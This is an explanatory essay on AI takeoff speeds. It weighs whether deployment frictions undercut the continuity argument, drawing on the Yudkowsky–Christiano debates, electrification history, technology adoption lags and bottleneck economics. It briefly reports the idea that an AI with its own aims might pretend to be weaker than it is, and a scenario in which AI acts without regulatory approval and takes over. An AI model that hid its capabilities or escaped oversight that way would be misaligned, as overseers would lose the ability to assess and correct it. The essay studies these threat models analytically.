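# Deployment frictions and whether AI will reshape the world before superintelligence

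## What is the continuity argument, and where does deployment enter it?

According to the continuity argument, artificial intelligence (AI) will improve gradually, so weaker systems will have changed economies, armed forces and politics well before the strongest systems exist. The friction reply is that even if AI improves gradually, laws, habits, costs and distrust may keep the weaker systems out of use, in which case the world will look fairly ordinary until late in AI's development.

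In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, debated on a blog how quickly AI would transform the world. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate and its sequel, Hanson expected a change like the Industrial Revolution, spread over decades, while Yudkowsky expected one that took between a few hours and a few years. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), defended the gradualist view in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Most later versions of the continuity argument go back to that essay.

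### The basic terms

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Computers surpassed the best humans in some narrow fields long ago. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the best chess program of 2024 a rating of 3643, against 2882 for the strongest human player on record. At those ratings, the program's expected win rate is 98.8%. The DeepMind researchers looked for principled reasons why AI in general should stop improving once it matches the best humans, and found none. Intermediate AI covers the wide range between the systems of the early 2020s and superintelligence, including the models on sale in late 2026.

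Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from significant capability to superintelligence. The classic usage, from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, starts that period at roughly human-level AI. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, finds both end points hard to define and prefers to measure AI's effects on the outside world. One of her measures is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical technologies such as batteries and robotics make in one calendar year.

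A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. Cotra sketches how a modest head start could become one. If a country is six months ahead in AI, and those six months bring the equivalent of centuries of progress in weapons technology, that country can probably impose its will on everyone else.

A pivotal act is a deliberate action by one actor that lastingly ends the danger from uncontrolled AI. *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, defines the term more broadly, as an action that will still make a large positive difference in a billion years, and lists examples. Preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences would qualify. So might copying human researchers into software and running them thousands of times faster than the rest of the world. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture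 about prime numbers, would not qualify, because neither would change the danger from AI. Arbital also lists driverless cars that destroy the livelihoods of professional drivers among the events that don't qualify.

### Christiano's definition of slow takeoff

Christiano measured takeoff by gross world product (GWP), the total value of the world economy's annual output. He thought it was a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages, though critics have since questioned how much it captures. By his definition, quoted in the transcript of a later debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He expected the same pattern at lower growth rates, with an eight-year doubling before any two-year doubling.

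If output grows at a constant annual rate g and has a doubling time of T years, then (1 + g)^T = 2, so g = 2^(1/T) − 1.

| Time for world output to double | Constant annual growth |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the recent pace) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

A slow takeoff includes four years of growth averaging about 19% a year, several times the recent pace, before annual growth reaches 100%.

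"Complete" means that the four years have to be over before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise nearly any history would pass the test, since a four-year period that ends in a one-year doubling already contains a doubling. If an economy grows by 3% a year for four years and then doubles in the fifth, output rises by less than 13% before the doubling year, and the takeoff is fast. If growth in those four years is instead 10%, 20%, 25% and 30%, output multiplies by about 2.1 before the doubling year, and the takeoff is slow.

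Going from an ordinary economy to one that doubles annually in five years is fast by everyday standards. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a blog post, objects that "slow" here means "smooth", and that a smooth takeoff could well take less calendar time than an abrupt one because useful AI arrives earlier and speeds up what follows. Christiano had made a similar point in 2018, writing that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. He guessed that the gap between AI able to push growth to 50% a year and AI able to push it to 100% would last years, rather than months or decades. Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

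Christiano wanted to use the definition to draw a conclusion about the world in which the most powerful AI will appear. If output has already doubled in four years, it will be a world "where crazy stuff is already happening", and most people will have noticed. Discussing the essay with readers, he contrasted this with the view he attributed to believers in fast takeoff, in which the world is much like that of 2018 except that somebody is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

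### The argument in steps

Written out, the continuity argument has four steps.

1. AI capability rises gradually, so somewhat weaker systems exist for some time before any given system does.
2. Companies, governments and individuals put each new level of capability to wide use soon after it exists.
3. Intermediate AI therefore changes economies, armed forces and the strength of rivals before superintelligence exists.
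4. No single actor, therefore, meets an unprepared world with a sudden lead.

Christiano based the first step partly on the record of other technologies, most of which had cruder but still useful predecessors, and partly on incentives. Developers try to make AI useful, so they are unlikely to go years without making a cheap and very large improvement. Yudkowsky disputes this step too, but the friction reply works even if he is wrong and capability improves perfectly smoothly.

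Smooth progress can also be quick. The DeepMind paper assumes "approximate continuity", which relates capability to the computing power, data and research effort that go into it, not to calendar time. If developers increase those inputs fast enough, capability can rise very fast without any jumps. Davidson (2023) tried to estimate how fast in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He measured takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of them. Assuming no discontinuities, he gave about a 15% chance that this would take less than a year and about 60% that it would take less than five. He called his probabilities "not robust", and they are best read as one careful person's guesses.

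The fourth step also has a gap. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) paraphrases a version of it from conversations. In that version, many projects advance together and share techniques through trade and theft, so the leader always has rivals only slightly less powerful, and the rest can form coalitions against it. This requires competitors to be close in power, which an economy transformed by AI would not guarantee if one firm or state had done most of the transforming. Kokotajlo wrote the essay to dispute the inference, using historical cases in which a small technological lead had produced a large advantage. He later added a note that his own argument had contained a big mistake, so the essay is better evidence of what people believed than of where they went wrong.

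### Capability, deployment and effect

The second step concerns deployment, which means putting a system to regular use in real work. Capability is what a system can do when given a task and the access needed to do it. Whether and how soon banks, ministries, hospitals and armies hand over those tasks depends on the institutions themselves.

Gradual progress in capability does not imply wide use. Suppose, as an extreme case, that AI companies produce a slightly better model every month for ten years, but the law forbids anyone outside those companies to run one. Progress would be smooth, yet AI would have barely changed the economy, armed forces and politics of the outside world.

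No one expects a ban that total, but the argument needs a premise to exclude the milder versions, and that premise is easy to leave unstated. In his short version of the argument, reproduced in Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano claims that there will probably be a slightly worse AI before an incredibly intelligent one, and that the slightly worse one "would radically transform the world", with growth and military power almost as great. The second claim assumes that people would adopt the system, and Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that barriers to adoption could break the argument at that point. *Continuity Assumptions* (Kulveit, 2022) makes a similar jump. It first infers from continuity that in-between systems will exist, which is reasonable, and then that things will get weird before they get extremely weird, probably in politics and geopolitics too. But a system in a laboratory makes politics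 weird only if people use it, or at least react to it.

Davidson distinguishes a capabilities takeoff, the speed at which AI's abilities improve, from an impact takeoff, the speed at which AI's effect on some part of the world grows. His 20% milestone refers to tasks that AI could readily automate, whether or not anyone has automated them. His best guess was that the capabilities takeoff would last about three years. He also thought, though only weakly, that actual deployment would take about ten years to go from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, provided the AI does what its makers intend.

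In the second step, "soon" has to mean that the deployment lag, the time between a system's first existence and its wide use, is shorter than the time left until superintelligence. A five-year lag hardly matters if AI takes thirty years to go from useful to superhuman, but the step fails if AI takes only four. Davidson's figures imply roughly four years, once his guess of under a year from human-level AI to superintelligence is added. Faster progress therefore makes the second step harder to satisfy, unless it also speeds up adoption.

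Partial deployment might still matter. Davidson put only about 15% on AI adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy before some AI could disempower humanity, so he thought substantial deployment was likely to come first. But $3 trillion is far less than Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff requires. Davidson estimated that it corresponds to automating about 6% of cognitive tasks, while a slow takeoff would have to double world output, which was around $100 trillion in 2023.

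Deployment friction is anything other than missing capability that delays or limits the use of a technology. Law, habit, distrust and the cost of reorganising work all count. Two other obstacles can look like friction from the outside, and everyday cases help to tell the three apart.

A robot vacuum cleaner that cannot climb stairs lacks a capability. Its owner would gladly let it clean the upper floor, and changing laws or attitudes would not help it get there.

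A clinic that has email but still sends referrals by fax has a friction problem. Email is the better tool, it works, and the staff already use it at home. But the forms, the filing system and the receiving clinics are all set up for fax, and nobody has the time or authority to change them all at once.

A bottleneck is a necessary step that stays slow and so limits the output of the whole process. Suppose a bakery takes 60 minutes to knead a batch of bread, 120 to let it rise and 40 to bake it. The bakery buys a machine that cuts kneading to 5 minutes, and the bakers use it for every loaf from the first day. A batch still takes 165 minutes, down from 220, so making kneading twelve times faster shortens the whole job by only 25%.

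The three obstacles affect different parts of the argument. Missing capability means that a system is not yet good enough for the job, which is compatible with every view of takeoff. Friction keeps capable systems out of use, which challenges the second step. A bottleneck limits a system's effect even when everyone uses it, which weakens the inference from the second step to the third. One institution can create more than one of these obstacles. A compulsory clinical trial is friction for a new drug that works but that patients cannot yet buy. The same trial is a bottleneck for software that designs drugs, because patients wait as long as before even if every laboratory uses the software.

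### One decisive act or a long shared process

The dispute matters for AI strategy because slow and fast takeoffs call for different plans. In the usual view, as Astral Codex Ten explains it, a slow takeoff leaves time to test weaker systems and involve governments, and the outcome depends on political and economic competition among many actors, with no single point of control. A fast takeoff gives little warning, and whoever has the first very powerful AI controls what happens next. Kulveit describes a corresponding split in people's work, between "steering forces" and "pivotal acts".

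Wide use of intermediate AI would separate the two settings. Most of its effects, such as lost driving jobs, better medicines or new weapons, would be the kind of events that Arbital classes as less than pivotal. According to the continuity argument, enough of these would accumulate to remove the conditions in which a pivotal act could succeed. Rivals would have strong AI of their own, governments would be alert to it, and a plan made for the world a few years earlier would no longer fit. That would leave a long process in which many states and companies each control a part.

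If friction holds those effects back, capability can rise gradually while the situation still resembles a fast takeoff, with very strong systems inside a few organisations and a mostly unchanged world outside. People draw opposite conclusions from this. Cotra suspects that many people who are relaxed about AI expect human-level systems within a few years and a transformed world only much later, if ever. Yudkowsky also expects weaker systems to change little, but thinks the change will then come all at once.

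But friction alone would not give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. Slow adoption in hospitals and ministries could leave the world unprepared without any AI developer gaining a sudden lead. Three or four developers could stay within months of one another, each able to respond to what the others did.

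## How did Yudkowsky and Christiano argue about deployment?

The fullest early statement of the friction reply is in a chat from September 2021. Yudkowsky posted a running commentary on Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds*, and Christiano joined him that evening. The transcript, *Yudkowsky and Christiano*, is long and often irritable in tone. It is mostly about whether AI will improve in jumps, and the remarks on deployment are scattered through it. They resumed a week later with Ajeya Cotra, in a conversation published as *Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky*.

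### Permission time

Yudkowsky began by arguing that design is no longer the slow step. He said researchers could already design a vaccine in a day but then spent years getting permission to sell it, so an AI that did the design in an hour would make little difference. If everything after the design took 300 days, for example, cutting the design from 24 hours to one would shorten the whole process by about 0.3%.

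Yudkowsky thought the same of aircraft, medical technology and housing. If people cared so much about doubling output, he said, they could open their borders and build houses. He argued that governments forbid this and would forbid AIs to build houses too. He also thought flawless machine translation might arrive years before the strongest AI, but that most barriers to trade, migration and hiring abroad would remain because language is only one of them.

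Approval is a bottleneck in the vaccine example, but it is friction in the housing example, where nobody is allowed to use the AI at all. Yudkowsky also counted all the time between design and sale as bureaucratic. Some of that time is spent manufacturing the product and finding out whether it works, and no government can remove those steps by changing a rule.

### Small improvements and large ones

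Yudkowsky argued more broadly that people have built an economy "which rejects improvement based on small amounts of cleverness" and rewards only cleverness large enough to get around the rules. His example was digital money. The authorities had already made e-gold, an early online currency, illegal, so a version that was 10% better would have been no use. Someone had to invent Bitcoin, which held off regulators long enough to grow to a trillion dollars.

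In the second conversation he applied this to a driverless car that can handle 99% of road situations, which he called almost worthless economically. He thought that if people could still build new cities, they could gain a great deal by fencing off the roads and admitting only such cars. He also found it very plausible that a world with open borders and no limits on the supply of housing and medicine would double its output before the strongest AI arrived, though perhaps not within four years. So his view was consistent with intermediate AI being useful. The car is an awkward example, though, because one that fails in 1% of situations lacks a capability that ordinary roads require.

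The claim about small improvements is that a new method must be better by some minimum amount before it is deployed. Suppose it has to be 30% better than the old one to be worth the trouble of getting it approved. Methods that are 5%, 10% or 20% better never reach the market, but one that is 40% better does. Capability can then rise smoothly for years with no visible effect before a sudden change.

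But the whole economy behaves this way only if the hurdles are about equally high in every industry. If the hurdle is 2% in software, 10% in logistics, 30% in construction and 80% in medicine, smooth progress clears them one after another, and the economy changes gradually. Yudkowsky himself named some industries with low hurdles. He could imagine programmers adopting a much better version of Codex, OpenAI's 2021 coding model, and artificial companions becoming a hundred-billion-dollar industry. He doubted that even ten times as many programmers would raise world output much, but said he could more easily be wrong about that.

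### Prototypes and the trend in output

Yudkowsky expected the decisive system to be a research prototype, far ahead of anything on sale, because turning prototypes into products takes so long. He said the company whose AI ends the world could use the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators approved the car. Christiano replied that self-driving cars would very likely be common by then, so the question would be whether their makers could add the new technology to cars already on the road. An update to a familiar product may need less permission than a new product.

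Developers might also hold back their own systems. Yudkowsky thought a company whose AI was impressive but not decisive would avoid showing it off, since that would attract unwelcome attention without saving the world. Astral Codex Ten adds another possibility from his side of the debate, that an AI with its own aims might pretend to be weaker than it is. Either would keep intermediate AI out of the economy even if regulators did nothing.

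Yudkowsky therefore expected world output to keep growing on trend, at about 5% a year by his rough figure, until everyone suddenly died. (Christiano put the actual rate at 3–4%.) Yudkowsky reasoned that world output is the sum of many interdependent activities, so a leap in one barely changes the total. Growth would leave that trend when an AI could act without approval from the FDA, the American drug regulator, or anyone else. At that point, he said in the second conversation, the AI would start its own economy.

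Yudkowsky was just as sceptical about political preparation. Christiano had written that most people would probably be alarmed before the strongest AI appeared. Yudkowsky replied that the world was in a sense alarmed by Covid, but the FDA still moved slowly, and rich countries that had got most of their own vaccines were not rushing to build more factories. He added that this didn't favour either fast or slow takeoff. It does weaken the continuity argument, though, because a government can be well aware of AI and still do little about it.

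### Where Christiano saw room for growth

Yudkowsky asked where there was room for a general AI revolution before AI became powerful enough to overthrow governments. Christiano listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines, then added computers and everything else that goes into data centres. He noted that the word "factories" alone covers a thousand different things.

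In the second conversation, Christiano said he did not understand why Yudkowsky kept returning to houses and healthcare. He argued that everyone expected those industries to change slowly, and that early growth did not depend on them. Cotra agreed that huge gains could come from industries that are mostly unregulated and do not deal with the public, such as chip and software research, manufacturing and shipping. Google was already using machine learning to divide work among its AI chips, and nobody had stopped it. Yudkowsky replied that this use would soon reach its limit.

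Yudkowsky conceded some of the argument about chip production as a whole. He considered a case in which making computing capacity is 2.5% of world output and then quadruples. World output would rise by only 7.5% as a direct result (he said 10%), but the supply of the main input to AI would be four times as large. He said this would feel to him like part of a runaway process. Christiano expected hardware and software to make up 10–20% of output by the time AI took over the work of improving AI.

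Christiano also thought it improbable that every country would refuse. Yudkowsky replied that the whole developed world rejects open borders, and that its regulators make the same mistakes "with an almost perfect precision". That rejection is a precedent for near-universal refusal, but it concerns a single policy. A country that builds automated factories can also undersell or outarm its rivals, which gives them a special reason to follow that admitting foreign workers does not.

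Still, if a country with a fifth of world output goes ahead alone and output elsewhere stays flat, its output has to grow sixfold in four years, or about 57% a year, to double the world total. Christiano's four-year doubling therefore needs either several large economies to take part or extraordinary growth in one of them. A country might gain a large military or industrial lead with much less growth.

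### Investment before transformation

Christiano expected heavy spending to be one early sign of transformation. He imagined Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, a massive expansion of chip manufacturing, and buyers bidding up the prices of the necessary inputs. In 2021 he put research spending at roughly $100 billion a year for hardware and $10 billion for AI, and he was betting that it would grow to something more like trillions. He thought investors would pay largely in the hope of future profits, but that revenues would probably be in the trillions too.

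He also cared about the amount invested because heavy spending would make a sudden lead less likely, even before AI had changed much else. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat one of the best human Go players in 2016, had leapt ahead partly because few people had worked seriously on Go programs before. When an industry has spent trillions, its engineers have already found most of the easy improvements, so a small team is much less likely to pull far ahead.

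Yudkowsky answered that investment on this scale requires huge profits that bureaucracy doesn't block. He also observed that the market values of Tesla and Bitcoin had soared without much effect on housing or steel. Christiano agreed about steel, and said its production might even fall as manufacturers moved capacity into computers.

In that exchange, Christiano had a narrow transformation in mind, at least at first. He estimated that Google was already 1% of the American economy, and in his scenario Google and its peers would be more like 10–20%. He said wide adoption "doesn't have to mean that many people", although he also predicted much wider use than Yudkowsky did. A few companies that buy chips, run AI and sell its output could account for most of the early growth. The argument from deployment frictions is weaker against this version, because slow adoption by hospitals and ministries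 would not hold it up. But this version is also less informative about how prepared those hospitals and ministries would be.

### What Christiano conceded

Christiano said the critical period starts when AI makes the whole research effort, humans and machines together, twice as productive at improving AI. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. Yudkowsky asked whether slow journal editors would count against the productivity gain. Christiano said he meant overall progress, with whatever bottlenecks exist in practice. If a human gatekeeper came to dominate the process, he said, the doubling would never come and he would have been wrong.

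He went further, saying that a hard takeoff (a very fast one) is "very likely" if people at first will not or cannot use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its capability, and then one day become willing.

For example, suppose AI could make research twice as fast as it is now in the first year, four times as fast in the second, eight times in the third, and sixteen times in the fourth. If laboratories use it throughout, the speed of research doubles each year. If a rule keeps it out until the end of the fourth year, research continues at its old pace and then becomes sixteen times faster almost at once when the rule is lifted, even though nobody has made a sudden discovery.

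Both halves of the condition matter, since an obstacle that nobody removes only slows things down. The obstacle also has to be in AI research, because removing delays in housing or medicine would not suddenly accelerate AI in the same way. Yudkowsky had acknowledged that legal barriers are low in software, so he would need other causes of delay there. He mentioned that large companies might not adopt AI for their own research, or that earlier versions might not have been good enough for it. The second is a lack of capability rather than friction.

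### Friction and jumps in capability

Much of Yudkowsky's case was about how AI's abilities could grow, rather than whether regulators would permit its use. He argued that a small change in design can produce a very large change in ability, as he believed had happened between the ancestors of chimpanzees and humans. He also compared self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, in which each generation of neutrons releases the next. In two nearly identical piles, the reaction can almost die out after 10,000 generations if each is 0.999 times the size of the last, or grow about 22,000-fold if each is 1.001 times the size.

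Astral Codex Ten separates the disagreement about regulation, which it calls contingent, from the one about jumps, which it calls fundamental. Yudkowsky and Christiano mix the two in the transcripts, partly because a prototype can be both technically surprising and years from approval. But either claim can be true without the other, and the combinations have different consequences.

| | Capability improves smoothly | Capability jumps |
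|---|---|---|
| People widely use intermediate AI | Christiano's expectation: a visible transformation, with strong rivals | A transformed world, in which one developer may still leap ahead |
| Intermediate AI stays mostly unused | An ordinary-looking world, with several developers possibly close together | Yudkowsky's expectation: little visible change, then a sudden break |

The friction reply depends only on the lower row, in either column. Even if AI were adopted promptly everywhere, a jump could still defeat the continuity argument. Companies could deploy each new model on the day of its release and output could double in four years, yet one laboratory might still find a missing ingredient that put it far ahead of the rest.

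Evidence that AI improves in jumps, such as AlphaGo's victory, is therefore poor evidence about whether regulators will delay its deployment, and the same is true in reverse for evidence such as a long wait for a driverless taxi licence.

### What each would count as evidence

Christiano's main frustration was that Yudkowsky predicted "crazy stuff at the end but no crazy stuff beforehand". He argued that if a system that ends the world can come out of nowhere, then products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes come out of nowhere too. Yudkowsky could answer that frictions such as bureaucracy would stop the product but not the catastrophe, but then revenue could not be used to test whether AI makes sudden jumps. Yudkowsky accepted that he knew little about the years before the end and claimed confidence mainly about the final phase.

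Christiano objected to Yudkowsky's claims that events had already vindicated him. A view can be true even if it is hard to test in advance, but Christiano fairly pointed out that ordinary years don't support such a view, because both sides predict the same things for those years. The claim about deployment frictions is easier to test. It implies that capable systems will go unused or make little money, and that lightly regulated industries will change well before the others.

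Pressed for observations that would favour one side before the end, they came up with several.

| Observation | Whose view it would favour | How they qualified it |
|---|---|---|
| World output grows 10% in a year, clearly because of AI | Christiano's | Yudkowsky's view does not forbid it; a rebound from a pandemic would not count |
| Spending on particular advanced AI projects passes $50 billion | Christiano's, weakly | Yudkowsky would not rule it out |
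| Such spending reaches $10 trillion | Christiano's, strongly | Yudkowsky guessed that Christiano's view made it about 20 times as likely as his own did |
| Tesla prepares a factory that can copy itself, including its mines, chips and solar panels | Christiano's | Christiano did not expect it before output had doubled in four years |
| AI looks very smart but adds little value | Yudkowsky's | Christiano thought it would be hard to measure |
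| AI overall grows slowly | Yudkowsky's | Yudkowsky might not predict it himself |

Christiano also mentioned huge projects in which Google automates itself without much economic effect outside. That is close to a pure case of friction, since the developer uses AI heavily and almost nobody else does. On a smaller scale, he said he would be a bit surprised if a factory halved the labour a task needs and the cost fell only half as far as the savings implied, and more surprised if it did not fall at all.

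The spending and growth tests are easy to check, but they don't cleanly distinguish the two claims. Investors can spend trillions on AI that few people use yet, as Christiano's remark about future profits implies. Growth of 10% would show that friction had been overcome somewhere, but ordinary growth could result from weak AI, slow adoption or a bottleneck further along. The gap between what AI can do and what it contributes to the economy is the most direct test of the friction reply, but neither man gave a number for it.

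Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on only one bet, which was about mathematics. In the comments on the first conversation, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by the end of 2025. Christiano gave about 8%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano restated his odds on a harder version, giving a 4% chance that AI would solve the most difficult problem in any contest from 2022 to 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given that result twice the probability Christiano had, so it should double a reader's odds in favour of his view, which is a modest shift for someone who began with a firm opinion. The result is evidence only about capability, because an AI needs no licence, customers or reorganised workplace to solve an olympiad problem.

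## Why does a useful technology change output slowly?

No regulator stopped American manufacturers from installing electric motors in the 1880s, but factory productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Economists explain delays like this by the cost of reorganising work, by investment that official statistics leave out, and by steps that stay slow when everything around them speeds up. Any of these can hold back output even if everyone wants the technology and the law allows it. Yudkowsky, by contrast, blamed regulators for most of the delay between a design and its effect on the economy.

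### Factories built for steam

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. According to Devine (1983), steam engines still provided about 80% of the capacity for driving machinery in American industry around 1900. Electric motors provided about 78% of it in 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory.

*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, by the economic historians David and Wright (1999), attributes most of the delay to existing factory buildings. A manufacturer with a sound steam-era plant had little reason to pull it down. Many kept their shafts, belts and factory layout and added electric motors. In this arrangement, called group drive, each motor turned a section of shaft that drove several machines.

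The large gains came with unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could have a single storey and lighter walls. Managers could place machines in the order of the work, so that materials no longer travelled back and forth. They could also alter one department without stopping the whole plant. But a firm usually needed a new building to get all these benefits, and many firms didn't build one until the investment boom of the 1920s. Electricity had also become much cheaper after about 1914, once large power stations were supplying whole regions.

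Total factor productivity in American manufacturing (output relative to the labour and capital used) grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after growing by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries. But productivity across the whole private economy rose by only about 22% over the decade, or 2% a year, because farming and other sectors gained much less. Even electrification's best decade fell far short of the 19% annual growth in output that Christiano's slow takeoff requires.

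Changes in the labour market also contributed to the surge. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 real hourly industrial wages were 50–70% higher than they had been ten years before. This gave employers a new reason to save labour and keep experienced staff. David and Wright attribute the surge to both electrification and these labour market changes.

Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. British firms could copy a mature system without repeating the American mistakes, but they didn't get the same benefit from it. Productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, up from 0.6% before the First World War. David and Wright suspect that management and schooling account for part of the gap, since American high schools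 were turning out workers whom the new factories could easily train.

### How long countries take to adopt

Electrification might be an unusually slow case. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country, for 15 technologies across 166 countries. They had no record of most adoption dates, so they inferred them from the shape of each country's usage curve, which is steep soon after adoption and flattens later. They date the invention of steam and motor ships to 1788 and estimate that the United States adopted them in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

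The average lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country was 47 years, and the median was 35. Lags had shortened steadily for two centuries, by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. The trend was about the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers. Comin and Hobijn left out about a third of the country and technology pairs in their data because they could not obtain plausible and precise estimates for them.

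In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo of the World Intellectual Property Organization extend the work to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and clean energy. They find an average lag of 41 years and estimate that the lag is about 67% shorter for technologies invented a century later, though some recent technologies have been slow.

| Technology | Year of invention used | Average adoption lag |
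|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 years |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

These lags measure more than friction. Each is counted from the first working version, which for solar power is a silicon cell made at Bell Laboratories in 1954. For decades after that, solar panels were too expensive for most uses, so much of the 56-year lag reflects a product that was not yet good enough. The shortest lags are also partly an artifact of the data, because a technology invented in 2009 cannot show a fifty-year lag by 2023, and one that nobody had adopted by then would not be in the sample.

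A technology can also arrive in a country without being widely used. Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies but falling behind in how much they used them. In the newer data from Fink and colleagues, developing economies use a technology on average about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. The gap has closed for mobile networks, but that measure counts everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone.

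Leading countries matter more to the continuity argument than the world average, and they adopt much sooner. Even so, the time may be short. Davidson's estimates imply roughly four years between AI that could automate a fifth of cognitive work and superintelligence, which is less than the internet's average adoption lag of six years.

### Investment that statistics miss

A firm has to invest in reorganising before it gains anything from it. Employees spend time learning new tools, managers redesign procedures, and for a while the old and new systems run side by side. In 2021, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described the result as a productivity J-curve. According to the summary of their argument in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026), technologies with many uses can require large investments in organisation and other intangible assets before measured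 gains appear, and statistics do not measure those investments at first.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each make one unit a day. For two years, ten of them stop making units to retrain their colleagues and redesign the process, and output falls to 90 units a day. Then the ten return to production, and all 100 employees together make 120 a day. Measured productivity is 10% below its starting level for two years, then 20% above it. On a graph, the line dips and then climbs, roughly like the letter J.

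Part of the dip is real, since customers get fewer units for two years. The rest comes from how statisticians measure output. If the ten employees had built a machine, statisticians would have counted it as investment, which is part of output. They don't count a better procedure, even though the firm has paid for it and will benefit from it for years. Productivity figures therefore understate what the firm achieves during the change. Later they overstate its progress, because they include the procedure's benefits but never recorded the investment that produced them.

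The long American pause before 1919 fits this pattern. Theorists have attributed such slowdowns to the diversion of resources into learning, to equipment and skills becoming obsolete sooner, and to faulty measurement. David and Wright, who report these explanations, think nearly all of these factors were present in American electrification. But the pause and the surge that followed are weak evidence for any one of them, because cheap electricity and expensive labour also arrived late.

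The J-curve complicates the friction reply. A firm in the dip has already adopted the technology and may be changing a great deal, so flat output does not prove that intermediate AI is going unused. But a disappointing technology would also lead to heavy spending with no visible return, and productivity statistics alone cannot distinguish the two cases in the early years. It would help more to check whether individual firms are redesigning jobs or have only bought subscriptions.

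Rapid improvement in AI could also prolong the dip. If a firm spends a year building procedures around one model, the next model may make them obsolete. Some firms will then have to pay for reorganisation twice, and others may decide to wait.

### One slow step

Computers have improved enormously, but the economy has not reorganised to match. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, notes in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) that a desktop machine now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. "But you and I are not 100 million times more productive," he adds. Over the same period the American economy kept growing at about 2% a year.

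A simple formula accounts for much of this. Suppose a job takes one hour, and a machine makes a share s of the work k times as fast. The unchanged part still takes 1 − s hours and the faster part takes s/k, so output per hour rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. It applies when every unit of output needs all the steps in fixed proportions.

| Share of work sped up (s) | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
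|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times the output | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

If a machine does half the work a hundred times as fast, output rises to 1.98 times its original level, and speeding up the machine further can add at most another 1%. If the same machine could do 90% of the work, output would rise to about 9.2 times the original level. Past a certain point, then, making an AI able to do more of the tasks raises output much more than making it better at the tasks it already does.

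The formula also assumes that people can move to the steps that remain. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy explains this with a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In his version, inventing something requires many tasks, none of which can be skipped. If machines do half the tasks instantly and the people who used to do them sit idle, invention goes no faster, because the other half still takes just as long. If those people retrain and help with the remaining tasks, invention takes half the time.

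The same model can explain how growth stayed steady through a century of automation. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, they free 1% of the workforce for the remaining tasks. If new ideas also get harder to find, so that each task needs 1% more hours every year, the two effects cancel out and growth continues at 2%. Growth accelerates sharply only if automation becomes much faster or if machines take over every task, because then no step has to wait for a human.

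### When tasks can partly replace one another

Most work doesn't require inputs in strictly fixed proportions. A builder with nearly free design software can plan more carefully and save some labour on site, but still needs labour to put up the walls. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the relative use of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. At σ = 0, proportions are fixed. Between 0 and 1, people use more of what gets cheaper but spend a smaller share of their money on it, and every task remains essential. At σ = 1 or above, unlimited output of one task would make total output unlimited.

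Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, combine tasks in this way:

Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

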